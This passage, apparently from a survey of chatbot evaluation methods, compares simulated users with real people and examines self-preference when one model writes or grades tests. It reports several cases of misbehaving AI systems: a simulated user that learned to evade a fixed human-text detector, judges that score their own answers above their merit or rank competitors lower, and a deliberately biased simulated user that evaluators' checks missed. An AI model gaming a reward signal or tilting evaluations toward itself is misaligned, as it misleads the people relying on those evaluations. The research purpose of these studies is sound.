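With only ten cases per line, the margins of error are wide, but all of them exclude a slope of 1. For naming conditions, there is no sign of any relationship.

The slopes for choosing care exaggerate the mismatch between simulated patients and people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did, whereas people's choices varied. If people score 30% on hard cases and 70% on easy ones, while simulated patients score 0% and 100%, the slope is only 0.4 even though both groups find the same cases hard. The simulated patients may therefore have had some idea of which choices people would find difficult. Their uniformity is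 still a serious fault, because conversations that are so alike add little information.

The team collected the human data between August and October 2024, and all the models date from that year or earlier. Newer chatbots may ask for missing symptoms more often, which would help real people more than simulated patients, who leave out less. The gap may have changed since then, but the 2024 figures can't show whether it has grown or shrunk. The newest of these parallel experiments, from 2026, is about which chatbots people prefer, not medical advice.

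### Ranking assistants

The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from SimulatorArena, a collection of conversations that Dou and colleagues built to test them. 107 crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants to solve maths problems or write documents, and rated each assistant out of 10. GPT-4o then took the place of each user, and a judge model rated the new conversations. Detailed profiles of the real users brought the judge's ratings of writing assistants closer to the users' own, as with the maths tutors.

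| Rank correlation with human ratings | Basic simulated user | With the best profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring, 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Document writing, 27 groups | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Maths tutoring, nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Document writing, nine assistants | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The 27 groups combine the nine assistants with three levels of difficulty or three types of document. Dou and colleagues treat the results for these groups as their main results, but someone who only wants to choose an assistant needs the last two rows. Even the basic simulated user ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did for tutoring, but neither version produced a ranking close to people's for writing.

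The human ratings explain the difference. The tutors' average ratings ranged from 5.61 to 8.41, so there was a clear order to recover. In the writing task, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, and the other two, small models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. Each average came from 51 conversations, so much of the order among the top seven is probably chance, and a second group of people might not have reproduced it either. The simulated users did rate one of the Phi-3 models much lower than the rest, so the ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was about 0.9.

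The same problem limits the ranking that Dou and colleagues later produced with simulated users alone. Of the 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for how well they interacted during writing, and the other scored 5.57. The scores are a reason to avoid that one, but they are little help in deciding which of the others is best.

The profiles may also have made the agreement look better than it would be in practice. A model extracted each profile from the real person's conversation with the assistant, including how well the person understood the problem and how much frustration they expressed. A poor tutor could have caused that confusion and frustration. The simulated student would then start its own conversation with the same tutor already confused and frustrated, which would tend to lower the rating. This can't fully explain the agreement, since the basic simulated users had no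 such profiles and still ranked the tutors well. In the league table, every assistant faced the same set of profiles, which removes the problem, but the team did not check those rankings with people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulators agreed more closely with the original human ratings.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 530 people from 52 countries with simulated versions of them. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One version was the ordinary model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were trained further, one on many people's preferences and the other on those plus the participant's own earlier ratings. GPT-4o then played each participant from a profile. In one condition it held its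 own conversations, and in the other it read the participant's conversations and ranked the models from those.

| Source of the ranking | Agreement with the person's ranking | Picked the person's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

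Agreement ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The last row compares each person's ranking with the scores the same person gave, so it shows how consistent people are. GPT-4o was far below that level and only slightly better than chance when it held its own conversations.

Yet the combined rankings nearly matched the human ones. The estimated popularity of the four models correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the human results, although high correlations are easier to reach with so few models. GPT-4o put all four in the same order as people did after its own conversations, but swapped the top two after reading people's conversations. Those two were only about 1.5 points out of 100 apart in the human results.

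Weak individual predictions can together produce a good ranking because random errors cancel out. If people choose one model over another 60% of the time and simulated users do so only 55% of the time, the preferred model is still clear over the 1,855 sets of rankings that Kirk and colleagues compared. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to choose one chatbot for everybody, but not to predict which one a particular person will like.

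### When a ranking survives

Errors that affect every chatbot equally leave the ranking intact, but unequal ones can reverse it. Let H be a chatbot's success rate with real users and e the number of points that simulated users add to it. The measured difference between chatbots A and B is then

S_A − S_B = (H_A − H_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If simulated customers add 12 points to chatbot A's score and 16 to chatbot B's, A will still rank first with a real lead of ten points, but not with a lead of three. A ranking is therefore most reliable when the chatbots' real scores are far apart and the simulated users favour neither.

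Neither customer-service experiment can show how much e varies between chatbots, because each tested only one agent with people. It probably varies most between chatbots that depend on their users to different degrees, such as one that asks good questions and one that asks none.

Simulated users can also be so easy to satisfy that they hide a real difference between systems. Suppose two refund chatbots succeed with 60% and 75% of real customers. If both pass almost every simulated conversation, the 15-point gap may shrink to a point or two, which is hard to distinguish from chance. On τ-bench, the most favourable simulated customer added 14 points, an increase that would matter little for a weak agent but could bring two strong ones close to the maximum score.

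The simulated user's ratings are another source of bias. In the PRISM-X conversations where GPT-4o played the user, it ranked the first model listed best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers randomised the order, so the bias cancelled out, but with a fixed order it could easily have decided the ranking.

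Favouritism towards a particular system is harder to remove. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four sets of tests the researchers used to check simulated users detected it.

Finally, chatbots may behave differently with simulated users, in which case the test ranks them on behaviour that real users never see. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score each message for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). In conversations with people, a sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other side's next message more sycophantic. In simulated conversations, the chatbots became less sycophantic after a sycophantic message from the user. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a chatbot that gradually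 draws people into mutual flattery, even if it ranked chatbots correctly on everything else.

### Limits of the human results

All these comparisons treat the results with people as correct, but most of the participants were paid to play a role. Unlike a real customer seeking a refund, they had to learn what they had bought from a page of instructions and lost nothing if the agent made a mistake. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of the human mistakes reflect real-life misunderstandings, but others may come from the role-play, as when a participant forgets one of the requests in the instructions. The agent's success rate with actual customers could therefore be higher than either experiment found with participants.

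The scoring adds to this uncertainty. In the 451-person study, participants judged the agent to have succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program counted as failures. They may have overlooked errors, or the program may have rejected acceptable solutions. Either way, a success rate of 63.6% doesn't mean the other 36.4% of customers would have been dissatisfied.

Role-play also removes the stress of a real problem. That stress may lead people to describe a severe headache less clearly or to call an ambulance without asking a chatbot. SimulatorArena is more realistic in this respect, because its participants chose their own maths problem or writing topic. But none of the experiments included a customer who gives up and comes back angry the next day. Each SimulatorArena conversation was a single session, typically a little over 20 minutes long, and the τ-bench tasks took people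 about ten minutes each.

Some participants may also paste the instructions into a chatbot and copy its messages, which would make the human results look more like the simulated ones and the measured gap smaller than the real one. In the 451-person study, GPT-5 checked every conversation for signs of AI-written answers and for reasonable effort, and the researchers kept only those that passed. However, in a sample of 51 conversations, the check rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. It may also have removed some careless or confused participants, even though real shops have to serve customers like them.

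Even honest and careful people give different ratings and answers on the same task. In SimulatorArena, both people in each of 34 pairs worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 56% of the pairs, their ratings differed by more than one point out of 10, and in 35% only one of the two reached the right answer. A simulated user can't match both people in such a pair, so comparisons need many participants to separate the simulator's errors from ordinary human variation.

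Human results also go out of date as people get used to chatbots. The share of PRISM-X participants who used language models every day rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. Experienced users may give more information at the start or know when to distrust an answer. A simulator that matched people in 2024 may therefore no longer match them, and one that was too skilful then may now be more realistic, even though the model is the same.

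## When the same model writes the test and grades it

A test is most likely to favour one chatbot unfairly when the model behind that chatbot also writes or grades the test. The model may show test-set self-bias, which means it does better on tests it wrote than on comparable tests from other writers. As a judge, it may also show self-preference, which means it scores its own output higher than the quality warrants. In the refund test, a model might write customer messages that it can interpret unusually easily and then, as the judge, give extra credit to replies that sound like its own.

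A high score on a model's own test doesn't prove either bias, because the test may be easy. Researchers therefore use a crossed design, in which every model writes a test and every model takes all the tests. For example, models A and B might each write 100 refund conversations and each power a chatbot that is tested on all 200, with a program checking the refunds.

| | Test by A | Test by B |
|---|---|---|
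| Chatbot A passes | 84% | 76% |
| Chatbot B passes | 78% | 80% |

Chatbot A scores eight points higher on A's test than on B's, while chatbot B scores two points lower. If A's test were just easier, both would score higher on it. Each chatbot does better on the test it wrote, by five points on average. This advantage decides the winner, since A leads by six points on its own test and B leads by four on its own. To measure self-preference as well, every model has to grade the answers.

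### Three models that each put themselves first

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The main task was translation rather than dialogue. The models translated into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, which have relatively little text for models to learn from. The researchers avoided common languages because strong models translate them almost perfectly, which leaves few differences to measure.

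Each model wrote 200 texts per language, following prompts that varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written a text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, so that a harsh grader and a lenient one could be compared. They defined a model's bias as

bias_i = θ_ii − (average of θ_io over the other models o)

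Here θ_io is the average rank of model i's translations in the test that model o wrote and graded. A negative result means a model ranks its own translations better than the other models rank them.

| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

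Gemini gives itself an average rank of 1.222, while its peers give it 1.509 and 1.457, which average 1.483. Its bias is therefore 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261. (The ranks in each column add up to less than 6, apparently because translations with equal grades share the better rank.) Every test ranks its own author first. Someone who relied on Claude's test alone would choose Claude, which both of the other tests rank last.

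The pattern held in each language separately, except that Gemini showed no bias on Kurdish. But the formula compares a model's average on its own test with its averages on its competitors' tests, which may be biased too. Suppose three equally good models should all average 1.5, but GPT's test improves GPT's average to 1.2 and worsens the other two to 1.65. Gemini's bias is then 1.5 − (1.65 + 1.5)/2 = −0.075, even if its own test is fair. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate how much each model's test favors it.

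### Writing and grading measured apart

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of writing alone by replacing the grading models with MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring program unrelated to any of the three. They measured the effect of grading alone by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
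| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models favoured themselves significantly more when they wrote and graded than when they only wrote. The researchers conclude that the two biases compound each other, but the combined bias is not the sum of the separate ones. Adding the first two rows gives −0.426 for Gemini, −0.682 for GPT and −0.396 for Claude, none of which is close to the measured result. For Gemini and GPT, grading alone produced a larger bias than writing and grading together.

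The human-written texts may explain part of this, since they differ from the generated ones in more than their author, and the researchers warn against comparing that row directly with the others. In the combined condition, the same model always wrote the texts and graded the translations, so the experiment covered only nine of the 27 possible combinations of writer, translator and grader. If Gemini had also graded translations of GPT's texts, the researchers could have separated the two biases on the same material. The experiment shows that both biases exist but not how they combine.

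### Why a model does better on its own texts

The models may have favoured themselves because they avoided difficult material. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with every text, so it might have left out sentences it couldn't translate. The texts were easier when the model also wrote a reference translation. Gemini's Bemba texts had an error score of 2.73 with one and 8.49 without. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Bemba and Aymara without reference translations, all three models still favoured themselves.

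The researchers' main explanation is that each model, when writing in a language it handles poorly, reuses its own set of words and phrases, even in texts on different topics. As a translator, it then handles text with these patterns better than its competitors do, and as a judge it may favor such text. In both languages, each model's texts were somewhat more similar to one another than to the other models' texts. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini's Bemba texts scored 35.8 for similarity to one another and about 32 to 33 for similarity to the other models' texts.

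Some of these habits are plain faults. The researchers counted repeated four-word sequences and found that 22.3% of Gemini's texts had broken down into repetition, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole string as "various other activities". When the models translated Gemini's faulty Bemba texts, 95% of Claude's translations kept the repetition, compared with 81% of Gemini's. Such texts can't fully explain the bias, though, because Claude wrote none and still had the largest combined bias.

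If repetitive habits cause the bias, a more varied test should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this by choosing three sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts: those most like the model's other texts, those least like them, and a random selection.

| Role and texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, least varied | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Writes only, random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
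| Writes only, most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writes and grades, least varied | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Writes and grades, random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writes and grades, most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Choosing varied texts reduced test-set self-bias in all three models, which supports the explanation, but it is only a partial fix. Compared with random texts, which are roughly what a tester would get without selecting for variety, the most varied texts made a clear difference to the combined bias only for Gemini. The method also requires four times as many texts as the test will use.

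The choice of language mattered more. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues think this is because all three models write varied English, with no distinctive habits to exploit.

The researchers also had the models write, answer and grade open-ended questions for a chatbot, a task closer to a customer-service test. In English the bias was −0.018 for Gemini, −0.205 for GPT and 0.005 for Claude. In Bemba it was −0.385 for Gemini, −0.218 for GPT and −0.180 for Claude. The English bias was near zero only for Gemini and Claude, although the researchers describe it as near zero. GPT favoured itself about as much in English as in Bemba, so writing the refund test in English would not be enough to make it fair. The models also wrote only single questions, so the results don't show what happens when a model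 writes a customer's side of a whole conversation.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In tests with right and wrong answers, a model can also gain an advantage by making the same mistake when it writes the test and when it takes it. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied seven models on maths and language-understanding questions. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, then compared this ratio on the model's own test with the ratio on a human-written test. The ratio was higher on the model's own test by an average of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written maths test would therefore look about 10% better than average on its own test.

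The researchers looked for three causes by letting the model supply one part of the test at a time. When the model chose the questions, the researchers had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer them instead of human experts.

| What the model supplies | Bias in maths | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
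| The wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

Each percentage is one cause's share of the three causes' combined effect. That total is larger than the overall bias, so the causes probably overlap, but they rank in the same order in both subjects. The answer key has by far the largest effect, and wording has the smallest, even though it is the most obvious candidate.

The refund test also has an answer key, which lists the correct outcome of each scenario. Suppose the model writing the key misreads the shop's policy and records that a leaking kettle can't be returned after 34 days. A chatbot that runs on the same model will probably refuse the refund and pass, while a chatbot that correctly grants it will fail. Scoring by program doesn't help, because the program only compares the outcome with the faulty key. The shop can avoid this by having an employee check the key. The shares in the table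 don't carry over to conversations with no single correct outcome, such as one about grief, because those have no answer key.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by using several models to write the tests. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct the answer key. The method then combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results. This brought the bias close to zero and raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. A shop could use a similar method for refund scenarios. But weighting by agreement also favors mistakes that most of the models share, and different models often give similar answers.

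### Bias or good judgement

Most research in this area is about the model as a judge. Panickssery and colleagues drew attention to self-preference in 2024 with a study of news summaries. They found that a model's ability to recognise its own summaries was correlated with a preference for them. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a model writes the better reply in 70% of cases and chooses its own reply 70% of the time, it may be choosing the better reply every time.

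To separate merit from bias, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the win rate a judge gave its own answers with the win rate a panel of three other models gave them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. The smallest Qwen model overrated its answers by 41.7 points. The panel was a reasonable but imperfect reference, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

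Style seems to account for some of the bias. When another model rewrote all the answers in the same lively style, the small Llama model's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also object that a judge is most likely to choose its own bad answer on a question it couldn't solve, where it may not know which answer is right and might choose any model's bad answer. To test this, they took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's and recorded how often the judge still preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and recorded how often the judge preferred that. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

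On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 35.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers, only 0.3 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave 62.0% to its own, 19.3 points more than it gave to other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting what the judges gave to other models' poor answers, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the experiment with news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were instead less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models.

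The 10.4% figure may be too reassuring for someone choosing a judge today. It is an average over many small models that often couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, and few testers would use such models as judges. The larger Qwen models kept much more of their self-preference.

This seems to contradict Chen, Wang and colleagues, who found less bias in larger models. The two studies measure different things, however. Roytburg and colleagues look only at questions on which the judge's answer was worse, and strong models have fewer of those. They write the overall bias as

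bias = (1 − a) · u − a · (1 − m)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, u is how often the judge chooses its own answer when it is worse, and m is how often it chooses its own answer when it is better. A strong judge with a = 90%, u = 60% and m = 95% has an overall bias of 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 points. A weak judge with a = 40%, u = 50% and m = 70% has an overall bias of 30 − 12 = 18 points. The strong judge is more likely to choose its own answer when it is worse, but its answer is worse on fewer questions. For a shop that wants to find its chatbot's rare failures, u matters even if the overall bias is small.

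### Judges that mark themselves down

Self-preference can also be negative. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 single requests. To control for quality, they compared only answers that two outside judges, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when neither was its own.

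Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias towards its own answers, choosing them 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points.

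These results depend on the two outside judges, whose scores for the same answer were within a quarter of a point of each other only 48% of the time, so many "equal" pairs may not have been equal. A neutral result also doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of almost exactly zero because its choices depended on the order of the answers, and it hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it.

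A tester therefore can't assume that a judge favours its own model. The direction of the bias may also depend on whether the judge scores answers or ranks them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from American doctors, then score and rank all eight answers with the names hidden. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It scored all the models strictly, and its competitors more strictly than itself.

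### Judging whole conversations

The same study also tested multi-turn conversations. Each of the eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. A Mistral model always played the patient. All eight models then ranked the eight consultations for each case after two, four, six and eight turns.

Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own consultation with the average rank from the other seven judges. Every judge saw the same text, so a model's skill as a doctor didn't count as self-preference. On average, judges ranked their own consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, with no clear change as conversations got longer. After eight turns, the gap ranged from 0.11 places for the smaller Qwen model to 1.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

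For the single questions, the average bias was 1.22 places, about twice as much. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also ranked it first, and its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of its competitors', which was still 0.73 places too high.

As in the translation experiment, the comparison slightly exaggerates the bias, because a judge that moves itself up pushes the others down. With eight competitors, if every judge lifted its own answer by exactly one place, the measured bias would be 1.14 places. A more serious limitation is that the doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows which judge is closest to expert opinion. The experiment also measures self-preference but not test-set self-bias, because Mistral played every patient. Testing for the latter would require each model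 to play the patient as well as the doctor.

Two simple safeguards failed in the single-question experiment. The bias was slightly larger with the models' names hidden (1.24 places) than with them shown (1.15). The list of scoring criteria made no clear difference, since the bias was 1.26 places without it.

Yang and colleagues had more success by having judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria separately, then taking the majority choice. This reduced the bias of the most affected models by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat with a bias of about 21 points.

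### Keeping the roles apart

The most direct remedy is to give each role to a model from a different company. If the refund shop is comparing chatbots built on GPT, Claude and Gemini, it could use a Mistral model for the customers and a Qwen model as the judge. Using a different model from the same company is probably not enough. In the medical study, judges ranked the answers of their company's two models 1.27 places higher than other companies' judges did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each judge's own answers, so it can't separate a preference for the judge's own answers from a preference for its company's. But half of the judgments should concern the other model's answers, so if judges favoured only their own, the average should be closer to 0.6.

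Another common remedy is a panel of judges from several companies. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and found less bias than with a single large judge. A panel reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. In K-Bench, a test of scientific assistants unrelated to the clinical benchmark of the same name, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 real requests from scientists and had three judges score the results. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 8.04 out of 10, 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, but both of the other judges preferred Claude.

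GPT-5.6 Sol scored Claude 1.8 points lower than the other two judges. With three judges, this lowered Claude's average by 0.6 points, more than the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge overall, so not all of the 1.8 points is favouritism, but being equally strict with every model, including itself, would not have changed the order. The researchers treat first place as undecided. The rest of the ranking was almost the same whichever judge they used.

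A panel can also be less of a panel than it looks. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, tested how seven models respond to risks to children, with three of the contestants as judges. Each judge scores a response from 1 (safe) to 5, and the combined score is

s = 0.70 · Claude Opus 4.6 + 0.25 · GPT-5.4 + 0.05 · Gemini 3.1 Pro

In most cases, Claude's score alone decides whether a response passes. A response fails if s is 1.7 or more. If Claude gives it a 2 and the other two judges both give it a 1, s is exactly 1.7 and the response fails. If Claude gives it a 1 and the others both give it a 3, s is only 1.6 and the response passes.

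The two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, 2.3% and 7.0%, while the next best model failed 21.7% of the time. The difference may well be real. The researchers chose the weights to match human labels, and on a separate set of responses the panel agreed with parents about as well as two parents agreed with each other (kappa 0.55 compared with 0.52). But even with that overall agreement, the remaining errors could still favour Claude. To check, the researchers would have to compare the panel with the parents separately for each model's responses.

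Evaluators can avoid this problem by excluding contestants from judging. A weaker rule lets every model judge but ignores its ranking of itself. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30 from all eight judges. Without its own ranking, its average would be about 4.67. If the same rule applied to every model, GPT-5.6 Sol would drop to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, while first and last place would not change. However, a model can still improve its own position under this rule by ranking its closest competitors lower, so judges with no stake in the result are better.

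Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by having their three models rank three weaker open models on Bemba. All three judges produced the same order and showed little bias, apart from GPT's treatment of one model. The open models differed clearly in quality, so the ranking was easy to get right.

Separating the roles has limits. A shop that excludes judges from the companies behind its chatbots may be left with weaker ones, which make more mistakes of every kind. Outside judges can also share a bias unrelated to who wrote the answer. In the eight-turn consultations, doubling the length of the doctor's replies was associated with a rank 2.7 places better. If all the judges favor long replies, a chatbot that writes them will have an advantage whichever companies the judges come from.

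A shop that has to use one of the competing models as writer or judge can at least repeat the test with a second writer and a second judge, trying all four combinations. If chatbot A wins every time, one model's bias towards it is unlikely to explain its lead. If the winner changes with the writer, the scenarios and customer messages need checking, and if it changes with the judge, the scoring does.

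## Two remedies: user models trained on real chats, and small human samples

Most models share some habits, such as writing politely and in full sentences, so having a different model write the refund test doesn't remove them. Some researchers therefore train models to write as real users do. Others keep the ordinary simulated users and correct the score with results from a small number of people.

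### Learning the user's side of the conversation

Developers train chatbots to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly for playing a customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat to write the user's next message from the conversation so far. The models, called UserLM, also learned to output an end marker where the real user had stopped writing. The researchers started from base models because versions already trained as assistants ended up matching real users less closely.

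UserLM also receives a goal, which GPT-4o wrote for each conversation by summarising what the user wanted. The goal lets a tester direct the simulated user to a particular task, but it has to be fairly vague, because a model given all the details simply repeats them. In the refund test, the goal might be "get a refund for a faulty kettle", and UserLM would choose the wording and when to mention the leak.

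The table compares the larger UserLM with GPT-4o playing a user from a prompt.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages (out of 100) | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 0.01 | 0.64 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
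| Keeping to the original goal | 71% | 95% | – |

In the test of roles, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the chatbot replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer its own question 61% of the time. A simulated customer that does this might start solving the problem that the shop's chatbot is supposed to solve.

Naous and colleagues also used UserLM to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant succeeded 57.4% of the time when UserLM played the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people played the user in these tasks, so it can't be compared with a success rate for real users. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added extra demands much more often, such as forbidding certain built-in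 functions. An assistant could fail for these reasons and still cope well with real users.

### Learning what users think

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) object that a model trained to imitate messages mostly learns their style. It may pick up someone's fondness for emojis and still express the opposite opinion. They instead trained a model with reinforcement learning. The model describes the user's likely state of mind in one of six respects: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating. A judge model then rewards it according to how well the description fits what the real person wrote. The model also earns rewards for complete replies that make the same points as the real ones.

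The researchers tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, emails and other real texts, using a different judge from the one in training. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the real replies, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model and 6.5 for a version trained by plain imitation. It beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3%, but by only 4.3% on chatbot conversations, the material closest to a refund test.

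In a separate study, 111 people each replied to a Reddit post and then rated three models' replies for similarity to their own. HumanLM's reply ranked most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. The replies were single comments, so the study doesn't show whether HumanLM can keep up a role for a whole conversation.

### Trained users on τ-bench

The 451-person experiment on τ-bench included both UserLM and HumanLM. It used a 100-point index to measure overall match with people. Different groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0, UserLM 62.0 and HumanLM 46.9.

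UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details, compared with 2.6 in people's messages, and 10.6% of them expressed certainty, compared with 1.0% of people's. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* explains the low success rates with these models by saying that they followed complex role instructions poorly, which fits their training. UserLM had learned to work from vague goals, while τ-bench instructions list exact products, conditions and preferences. The HumanLM version in the experiment had learned from Reddit comments about personal problems.

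A simulated user that makes the task harder is therefore not necessarily more realistic. In the programming study, the agent also did worse when UserLM played the user than when GPT-4o did, but only τ-bench had human results for comparison, and these showed that the success rate there had fallen too far.

### Combining realism with instructions

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this weakness in UserLM-2.0. They first trained a model to imitate WildChat users, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

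r = q · (c + h + t)

Here q is 1 if the conversation has no basic faults, such as copying out the instructions, and 0 otherwise. The term c is the share of the task's details that the simulated user conveys. The term h is 1 if a detection program classifies the messages as written by a real person, and t is a small bonus for ending after all the details have been conveyed or a penalty for ending too soon.

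The researchers retrained the detection program every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulated user learned to evade it by keeping its messages within a narrow range of lengths. Other detectors then recognised those messages as simulated more easily than messages from a simulated user trained with no reward for realism.

They call a conversation valid if it has no basic faults, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the details and passes as human with at least one of three detectors.

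| Simulated user | Details conveyed | Passes as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| UserLM | 64% | 50% | 13% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88% | 72% | 46% |
| Real users | 96% | 100% | 80% |

This is a large improvement, although the researchers trained the model on much the same qualities they measured. The test was also lenient, because the messages needed to fool only one detector. By a stricter measure, reinforcement learning made the simulated user easier to recognise. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's messages gave them an average probability of 9% of being real, compared with 25% for a similar detector on the version before reinforcement learning.

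When the task had one detail, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, but only 13% were when it had seven. A tester could generate two or three conversations for each one needed and keep only the valid ones, but the finished test will contain too many simple requests unless the tester replaces each rejected conversation with a valid one on the same task.

Rewarding a user model for conveying every detail creates a further problem. Gul and colleagues extracted the details of each task from what a real user had written, so real users appear to convey nearly all of them. If a customer never mentioned that the kettle leaked, the leak would not be on the list. The training can therefore teach a model to reveal facts gradually, but not to leave out a fact that matters, which is the mistake the refund test is about.

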